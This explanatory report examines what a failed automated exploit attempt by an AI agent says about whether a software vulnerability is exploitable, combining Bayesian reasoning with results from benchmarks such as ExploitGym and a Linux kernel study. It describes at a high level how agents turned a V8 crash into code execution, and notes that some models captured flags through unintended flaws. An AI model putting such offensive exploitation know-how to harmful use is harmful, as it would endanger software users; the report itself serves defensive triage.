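# Failed automated exploitation as evidence that a vulnerability is not exploitable

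## What can an automated exploit attempt show?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in a program that could let someone break its security rules, for instance by reading another user's files. An exploit is an input or a program that uses a flaw to do something those rules forbid. Many flaws never lead to an exploit, and security teams want to know early which ones can. Since 2024, researchers and companies have increasingly given this work to AI agents, language models that can run commands, read the results and try again. The agent tries to exploit a reported flaw in an isolated copy of the software. A success gives the team strong grounds to fix that flaw first, but the team has to decide what a failure means.

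Teams automate this work because they receive more findings than they can check. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which assigns public identifiers to known flaws, published over 48,000 entries in 2025. AI has since increased the number of findings. Anthropic, an AI company, and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes verification, disclosure and patching as the new bottleneck. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, quoted on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), listed 1,596 flaws disclosed to open-source projects by 22 May 2026. Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of them, about 6%.

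Companies face the same pressure. The software company Elastic runs a bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to report flaws. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report.

### From a report to an exploit

A finding usually starts as a claim from a scanner, an outside researcher or an AI model, which names a suspicious place in the code and a type of weakness, often without having run anything. An April 2026 post, *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, describes a simple chain of agents that starts by producing such claims. One agent reads the source code file by file and writes candidate reports. Another looks for a path by which input can reach the suspect code, a third tries to trigger the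 flaw, and a fourth tries to turn the resulting crashes into exploits.

An input that triggers a bug, for example by crashing the program, is a proof of vulnerability. Many writers call it a proof of concept, although some use that term for a full exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, stress that such an input indicates only that someone can reach or reproduce the bug. To do harm with it, an attacker must also obtain and combine exploit primitives, which are limited powers such as reading a chosen piece of memory. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divide the route to a full exploit into 16 capabilities that a program can check. They run from executing the faulty line, through triggering the bug and building primitives, to running code of the attacker's choice.

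A flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, shows how different a finding can look as work on it proceeds. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 real flaws, includes it as a case study. Google's automated bug-finding system ClusterFuzz reported the flaw in October 2025. In the benchmark, OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 received a brief description, the source code with build instructions, the compiled program, a five-line proof of vulnerability and a remote copy of the target to attack.

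The five lines crashed a debug build, which contains extra internal checks for developers, but produced only a harmless error message on the release build that users run. A team that stopped here could reasonably have dismissed the flaw as minor. The agent went on to work out which feature of the input was responsible, and wrote a variant that made the release build read memory beyond the end of an object. It extended this first primitive to read any address in the process and eventually to run a command of its choice.

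To prove the last step, the agent had to fetch a secret value, called a flag, that it could get only by running code with forbidden privileges. A separate AI judge then checked whether the agent had used the flaw in question rather than another way in.

Flaws in web applications tend to take fewer steps to exploit, but the agent works in a similar loop. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent receives a suspected weakness type, a file and line range, the source code and a running copy of the application. One component proposes how an attacker's input might reach the suspect lines, another looks up facts in the source, and a third sends requests to the application. An external check then tests for forbidden effects, such as access to data the requester should not see. If the attempt fails, the next round starts from the recorded responses.

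### What teams do with the failures

Published workflows differ sharply on this point. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, Czarniak (2026) recommends that the agent write a test program that attempts the exploit and runs automatically in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can access. If the run fails, the workflow discards the ticket, even if a syntax error in the test caused the failure. Engineers review only the successes. Czarniak concedes, however, that for flaws in authorisation or business logic, an agent with an unclear result cannot reliably tell an imaginary flaw from a badly built attack, and advises training staff to recognise the risk of false negatives.

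OpenAI describes a more cautious procedure for its product Codex Security. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, a finding that the sandbox fails to reproduce "remains unvalidated", and engineers keep the logs so that they can retry. A companion workflow, described in OpenAI's *Triage a backlog*, reads the code without running it. It labels a finding "not_actionable" only if evidence in the code rules the claim out, for example by showing that no path leads to the flaw. Undecided findings go into a separate ranked queue for further review. These are a vendor's accounts of how its product should work, and in both, closing a finding requires positive evidence. Sajadi and colleagues adopt the same rule and state that a failed run "does not disprove the report", which should stay under manual review.

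There is a reasonable case for the stricter filter, which requires working exploit code. JKU's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a post from an academic security institute in Austria, argues that if an AI agent reports a flaw that is not real, its exploit code will not work and no harm follows. If the agent misses a real flaw, the defenders are no worse off than they were without the agent. Requiring working code therefore spares human reviewers many false reports, with little downside.

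This reasoning omits the case where an agent reports a real flaw but fails to build the exploit. The filter then removes that report along with the false ones, and the defenders are worse off than if they had read it. How much this matters depends partly on whether anyone would have had time to read the report, and with a long backlog they may not have. The loss is easy to overlook when all the discarded reports are called false. *The AIpocalypse*, for example, uses "false positives" for the reports that drop out when its second agent looks for a path to the code, although some of them may describe real flaws for which the agent found no path.

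### Why success settles more than failure

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, a 2017 paper by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, gives a formal account of exploitation. A flaw lets an attacker push a program into a state its designers never intended, and from then on the attacker's inputs act as instructions to an accidental computer. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for that computer that violates a security property of the original software. Logically, one working sequence of steps is enough to show that a flaw is exploitable, but showing that it is not exploitable requires covering every way of entering an unintended state and everything that could happen afterwards.

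No general method can ensure that arbitrary software has no code path leading to an exploitable state. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that this amounts to solving a mathematically undecidable problem. In a passage about using exploit attempts to test patches, CSET adds that the absence of a successful exploit is not a mathematical proof of security.

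Successes need checking as well. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120 of them. Czarniak mentions that an agent can also report a confirmation when a malformed attack crashes an unrelated process. Once a check has ruled out such cases, a working exploit proves that the flaw is exploitable in the tested setting.

A failed attempt is compatible with at least five different states of the world:

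1. The report is false. The software behaves as intended, or the version under test does not contain the flaw. At Elastic, about half of the reproduction attempts do not confirm the finding, often because the person who reported it had tested an old, unpatched version.
2. The flaw exists, but an attacker cannot reach it. The faulty function may sit in code that the product never runs.
3. An attacker can trigger the flaw but gains nothing. Dullien proves that this can happen, using two versions of a small program that stores secrets behind passwords. An attacker who may flip one bit of memory at a moment of their choosing can steal a secret from the version that uses linked lists. Against the version that uses a plain array, the same power brings no significant advantage.
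4. A mitigation blocks the attempt. Mitigations are defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them, such as placing a program's memory at random addresses. When Wang and colleagues switched the standard defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer turn the V8 flaw into code execution.
5. An exploit exists and the tool did not find it. A tool that had given up on the V8 flaw at the harmless error message would have produced exactly this result.

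These states call for different responses. A team can close a false report. Unreachable code may become reachable when a developer adds a feature, and a flaw behind a mitigation becomes exploitable if someone bypasses the mitigation or turns it off. If the tool has missed an exploit, the software is already open to attack.

A team cannot tell why an attempt failed from a record that contains only "failed", and researchers have the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that failures in their benchmark may come from flaws that nobody could exploit, from a model's refusal to help with an attack, or from clumsy use of tools. They do not have a known exploit to check against for every task.

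Recording how far an attempt got narrows the possible reasons it failed. FORGE, the system that Shaikh describes, grades each attempt on four levels: no evidence, triggered, exploited and compromised. If an attempt triggers the flaw and then stalls, the flaw exists and the vulnerable code is reachable, at least in the test environment. The attempt may still have failed because the flaw is harmless, a mitigation blocked exploitation, or the system missed a working exploit. FORGE tests a small application that it generates around the vulnerable software package, not the original product. It designs the application so that exploitation is observable, for instance by leaving code execution outside any sandbox. Success there does not establish that a given company's software ever passes hostile input to the same function.

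### Exploitable by whom, and against what?

A claim that a vulnerability is "exploitable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the attacker gains, what access the attacker starts with, and which version and configuration of the software is under attack. Elastic's triage system covers part of this by checking who the realistic attacker is, whether that person already has equivalent access by legitimate means, and whether the attack requires a non-default configuration. A flaw that only a cluster administrator can use may give that administrator nothing new, while the same effect would be serious if an anonymous visitor could cause it.

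The choice of goal can also determine whether an attempt is judged a success. ExploitGym counts only unauthorised code execution. If a flaw let an attacker read private memory but not run code, the attempt would count as a failure, even though the leak could be disastrous for a server that holds passwords.

The statement should also include the date, because the people and tools that might attack a program improve even if the program and its flaw stay the same. On the same 898 ExploitGym tasks, with defences off and a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and its later model Claude Mythos Preview 157 times. A negative result from the older model would have become outdated within months.

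Suppliers use VEX documents, which are machine-readable notices, to state whether a flaw affects their products. Guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) lists five standard justifications for the status "not affected": the component is absent, the vulnerable code is absent, an adversary cannot control that code, the product never executes it, or built-in mitigations already exist. Each is a claim about the product that someone could in principle check. A failed exploit attempt is not one of the five, and on its own it fits better under another VEX status, "under investigation".

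A properly stated negative result for the V8 flaw would be roughly that GPT-5.4, starting from a known triggering input, did not achieve code execution in the standalone V8 program at the vulnerable revision with standard defences on. This is useful, but much narrower than "not exploitable". A team might accept it as a reason to fix another flaw first this week, but still want much more evidence before closing the ticket or telling customers they are safe. The remaining question is how strong the evidence from such a failure is, and which of these decisions it can support.

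## How far should a failed attempt lower the odds that a flaw is exploitable?

Suppose a team has 1,000 similar reported flaws, and 300 of them are exploitable by the kind of attacker and for the kind of gain the team has in mind. An agent attempts all 1,000 and succeeds on 150, half of the exploitable ones. The 850 failures are the 700 flaws that are not exploitable and the 150 exploitable ones that the agent missed. For a flaw picked at random from the failures, the probability of being exploitable has therefore fallen from 30% to 150 in 850, or about 18%.

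Two numbers determine this result. The prior, p, is the probability that a flaw is exploitable before the team knows how the attempt went. The sensitivity, s, is the share of exploitable flaws that this tool, run in this way, succeeds in exploiting. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation, combines them. An exploitable flaw produces a failure with probability 1 − s. A flaw that is not exploitable produces a failure every time, as long as the team has checked its successes well enough to exclude false ones. The overall probability of a failure is p(1 − s) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − ps. The posterior, meaning the probability that the flaw is exploitable given that the attempt failed, is the part of this total that comes from exploitable flaws:

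posterior = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

| Prior | s = 10% | s = 50% | s = 90% | s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% | 4% |

If a tool that catches one exploitable flaw in ten fails, the odds that the flaw is exploitable barely fall. They fall much further if the tool catches nine in ten, but a flaw that looked 80% likely to be exploitable is still 29% likely to be after the failure, which is about the starting probability for the flaw in the middle row.

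The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. A failure multiplies the odds by 1 − s, whatever the prior was, so a team can work out the sensitivity it needs to reach a target. A probability of 30%, for example, corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. To bring it below 5% with a single failed attempt, the team needs a tool with a sensitivity of about 88%, and to bring it below 1%, about 98%.

### Absence of evidence

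In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) uses Bayes' theorem to show that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, contrary to the familiar slogan, when three conditions hold. The investigator must not already be certain of the hypothesis, the evidence sought must be more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the investigator must take into account everything else they know.

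The condition about likelihood matters most. If exploit attempts never produce false successes, it holds whenever s is above zero. A failure is then always some evidence that the flaw is not exploitable, even if it only lowers the probability that the flaw is exploitable from 30% to 28%.

The slogan remains true when the condition isn't met. In one of Stephens's examples, a person looks for bear tracks around a cabin and finds none. This is normally evidence that no bear visited, but it is no evidence either way if a friend staying at the cabin covers up every track, or if the person never looked. Likewise, an agent that loses its connection before it sends anything to the target has zero sensitivity in that run, so the posterior equals the prior, even though the log may show the same "failed" as it would for a thorough attempt.

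Stephens points out that the argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who examined the slogan through the example of missing intermediate fossils, measures strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. He notes that other measures would need other definitions. For a failed exploit attempt, the ratio is 1 to 1 − s, where s is the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 10%, a failure is only 1.1 times as probable for an unexploitable flaw as for an exploitable one. With 90%, it is ten times as probable. Much of the slogan's appeal probably comes from cases of low sensitivity. Stephens mentions drug trials, where a badly designed study that finds no difference between a drug and a placebo gives little reason to think there is none.

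Brewer's more recent *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* objects that the probabilistic approach makes sense only where investigators have a high expectation of finding evidence. Palaeogeologists usually do not, yet they still appeal to missing evidence because, Brewer argues, doing so helps them investigate related auxiliary hypotheses. The formula does not require a high expectation, since a low s simply produces a small update. But Brewer's account does describe a sensible use for failures by a weak tool. An engineer reading the log of a failed run may ask whether input can reach the suspect code at all, and the answer may be stronger evidence than the failure itself. The probability should hardly change until someone has that answer.

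### Running the tool again

After a failure, the easiest next step is often to run the same agent again. A language model's output is partly random, so another run may take a different route. How much further a second failure should lower the odds depends on how similar the two runs are.

Suppose two tools each succeed on half of exploitable flaws in a single run. The first has a 50% chance of exploiting any exploitable flaw on each run, independently of earlier runs. Each failure therefore halves the odds that a flaw is exploitable, and four failures lower the probability from 30% to 18%, 9.7%, 5.1% and finally 2.6%. The second tool exploits half of the exploitable flaws on the first run and never exploits the rest, perhaps because they need a technique that the model lacks. The first failure lowers the probability to 18%, and further failures leave it unchanged. A team that has run each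 tool only once per flaw cannot distinguish the two tools.

Most tools probably fall between these extremes, because each flaw has its own success rate per run. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on repeated attempts by language models, gives the general formula. If r is the success rate per run on a problem, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − r)^k, and the failure rate for a set of problems is the average of that chance across the set. If the rates for exploitable flaws were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would be 1/(k + 1). One run would miss half of them, as before, but four runs would still miss a fifth, and four failures would lower the 30% chance that a flaw is exploitable to 7.9%.

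Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined this pattern in data on mathematical problems and on attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all problems, it usually fell much more slowly, because a small fraction of them had extremely low success rates. Early attempts succeed on the easy problems, so those that remain are increasingly ones on which another attempt is unlikely to succeed.

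*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. The study gave an agent the patches for 100 flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Researchers had already exploited all 100 for a Google reward programme. The agent had to write a proof of vulnerability for each flaw, not a full exploit. It succeeded on 56 flaws in one run and on 52 in an identical second run. If the runs had been independent, it should have succeeded at least once on about 79 flaws, but it did so on only 63. The second run succeeded on 45 of the 56 flaws (80%) that the agent had triggered in the first run, compared with 7 of the 44 (16%) that it had not. A third run on the remaining 37 added one more success, and further repetitions added none.

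A team that treated the first two runs as independent would give the second failure too much weight. In an example that starts with a 30% probability that the flaw is exploitable and counts a trigger as a success, the first failure lowers the probability to 16%. A second failure would lower it to about 8% if the runs were independent, but the overlap that Pu and colleagues observed implies about 14%.

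Still, some runs fail by bad luck. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must find flaws in mobile apps and prove them with working exploits, tested each combination of app, agent and attack conditions in two independent runs. Of the 77 combinations that produced an exploit, 44 did so both times and 33 only once. Exploits against an app's server were easier to repeat than attacks by one app on another on the same device, where timing and setup varied between runs.

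Switching models changes the results more than rerunning the same model does, but the results still overlap. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 exploited 91 of those 157 (58%), but only 29 of the other 741 (about 4%). Some of the 741 may not be exploitable by anyone, which would explain part of this gap. Still, Mythos Preview, the stronger model, missed 29 flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited, so a team with access to both gains something from running both.

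### When every run fails for the same reason

Runs can also fail together because of something outside the model. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four older models 100 times each against a server with three deliberately weak services. The number of runs that broke into all three ranged from 25 to 85, depending on the model. If the weakest model's runs were independent, four attacks in a row would be incomplete about 32% of the time, even though all three services were exploitable. For Claude Sonnet 4, however, the main obstacle was an outage at its provider, which cut short 39 of its 100 runs. Ten failed attempts during that outage would have been very little evidence about whether the server was exploitable.

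Stone and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they estimated the location of the plane, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. They represented the wreck's possible positions by 75,000 points, each with a probability. After every unsuccessful search, they multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. This is the same update as for a failed exploit attempt, applied to many hypotheses at once.

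In one of these searches, the searchers listened for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders. Stone and colleagues capped the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 90%, because estimates from manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic. They gave each beacon an 80% chance of having survived the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the search had a 92% chance of detecting at least one. If they either both survived or both failed, the chance was only 72%. The analysts gave more weight to the second case and used 77%.

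Even this was too high. Searchers found the wreck in 2011, in an area that the acoustic search had covered. A recovered beacon gave no signal in tests, even with a charged battery, and both beacons had probably failed. The analysts had prepared an alternative map assuming that neither beacon worked, and it gave the actual site a high probability. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that the planners would not have found the wreck if they had assumed the area was empty because it had been searched.

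Stone and colleagues had allowed a 70% chance that an earlier search of the sea surface had been ineffective for unknown reasons. A security team can make a similar allowance. Suppose a tool catches 90% of exploitable flaws when its test environment works, but there is a 20% chance that the environment is broken in a way that defeats every attempt. One failure then lowers the chance that the flaw is exploitable from 30% to about 11%, compared with 4% if the environment were certain to work. Repeated failures in the same environment cannot lower it below about 8%.

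Running the same test on a flaw known to be exploitable, as a positive control, reduces this doubt. The Air France search had a rough control by accident. Its sonar picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, which gave the analysts good reason to believe it was working.

### The rule of three

Some teams will run an agent dozens of times against one important flaw and see no success. Medical statisticians have a rule for such cases, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. If none of n patients has had a certain complication, one can be 95% confident that the risk per patient is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains the derivation for surgeons. If the true risk is r, the chance of seeing no case among n independent patients is (1 − r)^n. The upper limit is the value of r at which this chance drops to 5%,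 which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or close to 3/n when n is above 30.

For exploit attempts, 100 independent failures put the upper limit on the success rate per run at about 3%. Twenty failures put it at 14%. With four failures the approximation is poor, and the exact limit is 53%, so the record is still compatible with a tool that succeeds in half of its runs. Eypasch found the same problem in published series of keyhole operations with no major vascular injuries. One series was compatible with a risk of four in 1,000, and another with a risk of 12 in 100.

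The limit applies to this tool's success rate with these settings against this target, not to the probability that the flaw is exploitable. A hundred failures are equally likely whether no exploit exists or the only exploit requires a technique the tool never tries. In the second case, the tool's success rate is zero, but anyone who knows the technique could exploit the flaw.

Even a 3% success rate per run may not be reassuring. If the true rate were at that limit, an attacker who made another hundred independent runs with the same tool would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit is therefore most useful for comparing the team's effort with the effort an attacker could make.

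The rule also ignores everything the team knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, but the older agent was known to cause such reactions in about 0.15% of patients. With a prior centred on that figure, the 95% limit falls to 0.11%. Leaving out prior knowledge does not make the analysis neutral, because priors that statisticians regard as uninformative can give upper limits from almost zero to 24% after ten trials without an event.

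Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate in later calculations. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper limit as the false alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disease, lower than the 5.3% given by their best estimate of that rate.

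A security team can make the same mistake. Suppose a tool fails on all 20 positive controls. The upper limit on its sensitivity is 14%, and using that figure in the formula would lower the probability that a flaw is exploitable from 30% to 27%, although the test may have provided no evidence. A low estimate of s is the cautious choice when a team is deciding whether to relax about a flaw.

### Finding values for p and s

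A tool's success rate on a backlog is the product of the share of reports that are exploitable (p) and the share of those that the tool exploits (s), so the rate alone isn't enough to determine either. A 15% success rate could mean that 15% of the reports are exploitable and the tool exploits every one, in which case a flaw it fails on is not exploitable. If 30% are exploitable and the tool exploits half of them, a flaw it fails on still has an 18% chance of being exploitable. If 75% are exploitable and it exploits a fifth of them, that chance is 71%. To separate these cases, a team needs to estimate s from flaws it knows to be exploitable, and p from something other than the tool's own results.

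The record of similar flaws is a natural starting point for p. If engineers have investigated 20 comparable reports and found six exploitable, the prior is about 30%. Such records often contain few cases. The analysts in the Air France case had only nine earlier accidents for one part of their prior, and they combined the pattern from those accidents with two other sources, weighting each by judgement. Records of exploitation are also biased, because a flaw that nobody managed to exploit is usually recorded as unexploitable. Past misses therefore lower the prior for new flaws.

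The source of a report matters too. For V8, Wang and colleagues found that agents succeeded relatively more often on flaws reported by people than on those found by ClusterFuzz. They suggest that people tend to report bugs with a clear security impact, while automated testing turns up many shallow crashes. That would justify giving human-reported flaws higher starting odds of being exploitable, although the agents may just have found them easier to exploit.

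The prior should include the chance that the report is false. An attempt that triggers the flaw but fails to exploit it can then raise the probability that the flaw is exploitable, because triggering it rules out a false report. If 500 of the 1,000 reports are false, 300 are exploitable and 200 are real but harmless, an agent that triggers every real flaw and exploits half of the exploitable ones will trigger 500 flaws and exploit 150. Of the 350 it triggers but fails to exploit, 150 are exploitable, or 43%, up from 30% before the attempt. A team that recorded only "failed" would instead lower the probability to 18%. This illustrates Stephens's condition that investigators must take everything they know into account.

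Sensitivity varies with the type of flaw, so an average over all types can mislead. In the kernel study by Pu and colleagues, the agent triggered 14 of 16 out-of-bounds flaws, in which the program accesses memory outside an object's bounds. It triggered 42 of 82 flaws in which the program uses memory after releasing it or releases it twice, and 7 of 24 race conditions, which depend on the precise timing of operations that run at the same time. If these rates held for exploitation, a failed attempt would lower a prior of 30% to 5% for an out-of-bounds flaw but only to 23% for a race condition. Using the overall rate of 56% would give 16% for both.

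The agent's success can also depend on the information it receives. It succeeded in 6 of 8 cases where the developers' note on the patch gave concrete steps for triggering the problem, and in 6 of 13 where the note did not acknowledge a triggerable problem. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but a sensitivity measured with detailed reports may not hold for an agent that is given only a one-line scanner warning.

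A researcher had already exploited every flaw in that study. Even when the type of flaw and the information match closely, a sensitivity measured on them may be too high for the flaws a team most needs to know about, which are those whose exploits nobody has found yet.

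## How often do automated tools miss exploitable flaws?

A tool's miss rate is the share of exploitable flaws that it fails to exploit, or one minus its sensitivity. Researchers can measure it exactly only on flaws known to be exploitable, usually because someone has already written an exploit. Many benchmarks also include flaws that nobody has exploited, and some of those may be harmless. If a tool fails on 80% of such a benchmark, its miss rate could be 80% or much lower. That range narrows as later tools exploit flaws that earlier ones could not.

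### Flaws that someone has already exploited

CVE-Bench is a set of 40 critical, exploitable flaws in web applications. According to Lee and Brumley, the best agents in the original CVE-Bench evaluation could exploit up to 13% of them. AXE, the system by Sajadi and colleagues, exploited 30% and missed 70%, even though it starts with a suspected weakness type and a location in the code. If a tool with this sensitivity fails once on a flaw that had a 30% probability of being exploitable, that probability falls only to 23%.

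The Linux kernel study by Pu and colleagues gives a lower limit on the miss rate for a harder type of target. In its first run, their agent failed to trigger 44 of 100 flaws that people had already exploited. An agent must trigger a flaw to exploit it, so the miss rate for full exploits would have been at least 44%, and probably much higher, since triggering is an early step.

Tools can also do far better than this. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency on a blockchain. Each contract had suffered a real attack, reported after the models' training data ended. The models had eight attempts per contract to find the flaw and take the funds in a simulation. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, so the upper 95% limit on its miss rate is about 22%. Every other model missed at least one. If a similar contract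 had a 30% prior probability of being exploitable, eight failed attempts by Mythos Preview would lower that probability to about 9% or less.

### The 898 flaws in ExploitGym

A tool's success rate is harder to interpret when some of the flaws tested may be unexploitable. Shaikh reports that FORGE succeeded on 67.8% of 603 published flaws, which leaves about 194 failures. A flaw can get a CVE entry without anyone having exploited it, so some of the 194 may be flaws that no tool could exploit. FORGE's miss rate could therefore be anywhere between zero and 32%. That range applies only to attacks on the small applications that FORGE generates, which may be easier targets than real products.

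ExploitGym allows a narrower estimate because several models attempted the same flaws. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each comes with an input that triggers the flaw, so the set should contain almost no false reports. For their main results, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences, withheld the patch, and gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per flaw.

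Between them, seven models exploited 190 of the 898 flaws within two hours. Wang and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit, which brought the total to 239, so at least that many flaws are exploitable with defences off. The table compares four of the two-hour runs with that total. The last column gives the probability that a flaw is exploitable after the model has failed on it once, assuming a 30% prior probability that it is exploitable.

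| Model | Exploited in two hours | Missed, as a share of the 239 | Probability after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 34% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 50% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 77% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 94% | 29% |

In May 2026, a failure by Mythos Preview was some evidence that a flaw was not exploitable, while a failure by Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only months earlier, was almost no evidence. Both miss rates are also minimums, because some of the 659 flaws that no model exploited are probably exploitable too, and every model missed those. In the extreme case, if all 898 flaws are exploitable, Mythos Preview missed 83% of them, and its failure lowers a 30% prior only to 26%.

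The count of 239 may include a few errors by the AI judges that checked the exploits. For the two Claude models in the table, Wang and colleagues used one judge instead of two. When they compared that judge with human experts, it wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At the same rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which would hardly change the table.

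A newer version of a model can miss more exploitable flaws than the previous one. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only 7 flaws, fewer than half as many as Opus 4.6, partly because it often stopped early. The ranking of models can also change with the target. Mythos Preview exploited more flaws in total than GPT-5.5 and was ahead on ordinary programs and V8, but in the kernel it exploited 12 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 22. Mythos Preview therefore missed at least 10 of the kernel flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited.

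Part of the kernel set comes from kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for working kernel exploits. Every flaw in that part therefore has a known exploit, so the results for it could give an exact miss rate. However, Wang and colleagues give only a total for the kernel, which also includes flaws that an automated bug finder reported and that may not be exploitable.

### Time limits

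The two-hour limit affected the models differently. Opus 4.6 made almost all of its progress in the first 30 minutes and then levelled off at about 15 successes, even with six hours available. Mythos Preview kept exploiting new flaws well past two hours, and its total had not clearly levelled off when the time ran out. In the six-hour runs, the models exploited 49 flaws that no model had exploited in two hours. Mythos Preview must have exploited nearly all of these, although some of the successes may be due to a second attempt rather than the extra time.

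A team therefore loses little by stopping a model like Opus 4.6 early, because more time would not make a failure more informative. With a stronger model, a failure after two hours may just mean that the exploit takes longer. Mythos Preview was still running at the time limit on 24% of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 on 36%.

Some exploits take more than a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser without expert guidance. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the public version's defences. Adapting the exploit to the public version took another 12 hours. This task is harder than exploiting an already reported flaw, and Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. Still, a team that stopped the test after a full day would have recorded a failure.

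### Estimating how many flaws are exploitable

Calculating the miss rates requires knowing how many flaws in ExploitGym are exploitable. That total is unknown, but a standard method can estimate it. Ecologists catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later take a second catch. If the second catch includes half of the marked fish, they assume it includes half of all the fish in the lake.

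The successes of two models can take the place of the two catches. GPT-5.5 exploited 91 of Mythos Preview's 157 flaws, or 58%. If it also exploited 58% of all exploitable flaws, its 120 successes imply a total of about 207:

157 × 120 / 91 ≈ 207

This estimate is too low, since the same study shows that at least 239 of the flaws are exploitable. The calculation assumes that GPT-5.5 is no more likely to exploit a flaw that Mythos Preview exploited than one it missed, but a flaw that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the other. Mythos Preview failed to exploit 82 flaws in two hours that another run did exploit. GPT-5.5 exploited 29 of these (35%), compared with 58% of the flaws that Mythos Preview exploited in that time.

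Such mistakes make a failure look more reassuring than it is. If there were 207 exploitable flaws in total, Mythos Preview's sensitivity would be 76%, and a failure would lower a 30% prior to about 9%. If there were 239, a failure would lower it only to 13%. A team that runs two models over its own backlog can use the overlap to estimate a rough minimum for the number of exploitable flaws, if it expects the models to miss many of the same ones. If the models had opposite strengths, the estimate could be too high.

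### How soon later models overturned the failures

Within four months, the minimum had risen far above 239. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, gives Astra a success rate of 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI used a revised version with 869 flaws, so Astra exploited about 368. If the revised set is the original with 29 flaws removed, Astra exploited at least 129 flaws that no model in the May study had exploited, even in the six-hour runs.

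The May results look weaker when measured against 368 exploitable flaws. Mythos Preview missed at least 57% of them, GPT-5.5 at least 67% and Opus 4.6 at least 96%. If a flaw had a 30% chance of being exploitable beforehand, a failure by Mythos Preview lowers that chance to no lower than 20%, not 13%. A direct count supports the same conclusion without a prior estimate. Of the 741 flaws Mythos Preview failed on in its two-hour run, at least 211, or 28%, were exploitable.

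Astra failed to exploit about 58% of the flaws, but nobody knows how many of those are exploitable, so its miss rate is at most 58%. If a similar flaw had a 30% prior probability of being exploitable, one failure by Astra would therefore lower that to 20% or less. The true miss rate may prove to be close to the 58% limit once later models are tested, as it did for Mythos Preview.

Other models also scored higher in September than Mythos Preview's 17.5% (157 successes) in May. The same announcement lists Claude Opus 5 at 22.0%, Claude Mythos 5 at 28.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.3% and Claude Mythos 5.1 at 30.4%. Not all of this rise comes from better models, because the rules had changed. OpenAI kept the test environment offline throughout each run and limited tokens (the units of text that a model produces) instead of time. When it tested a model at several levels of reasoning effort, it published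 the best result.

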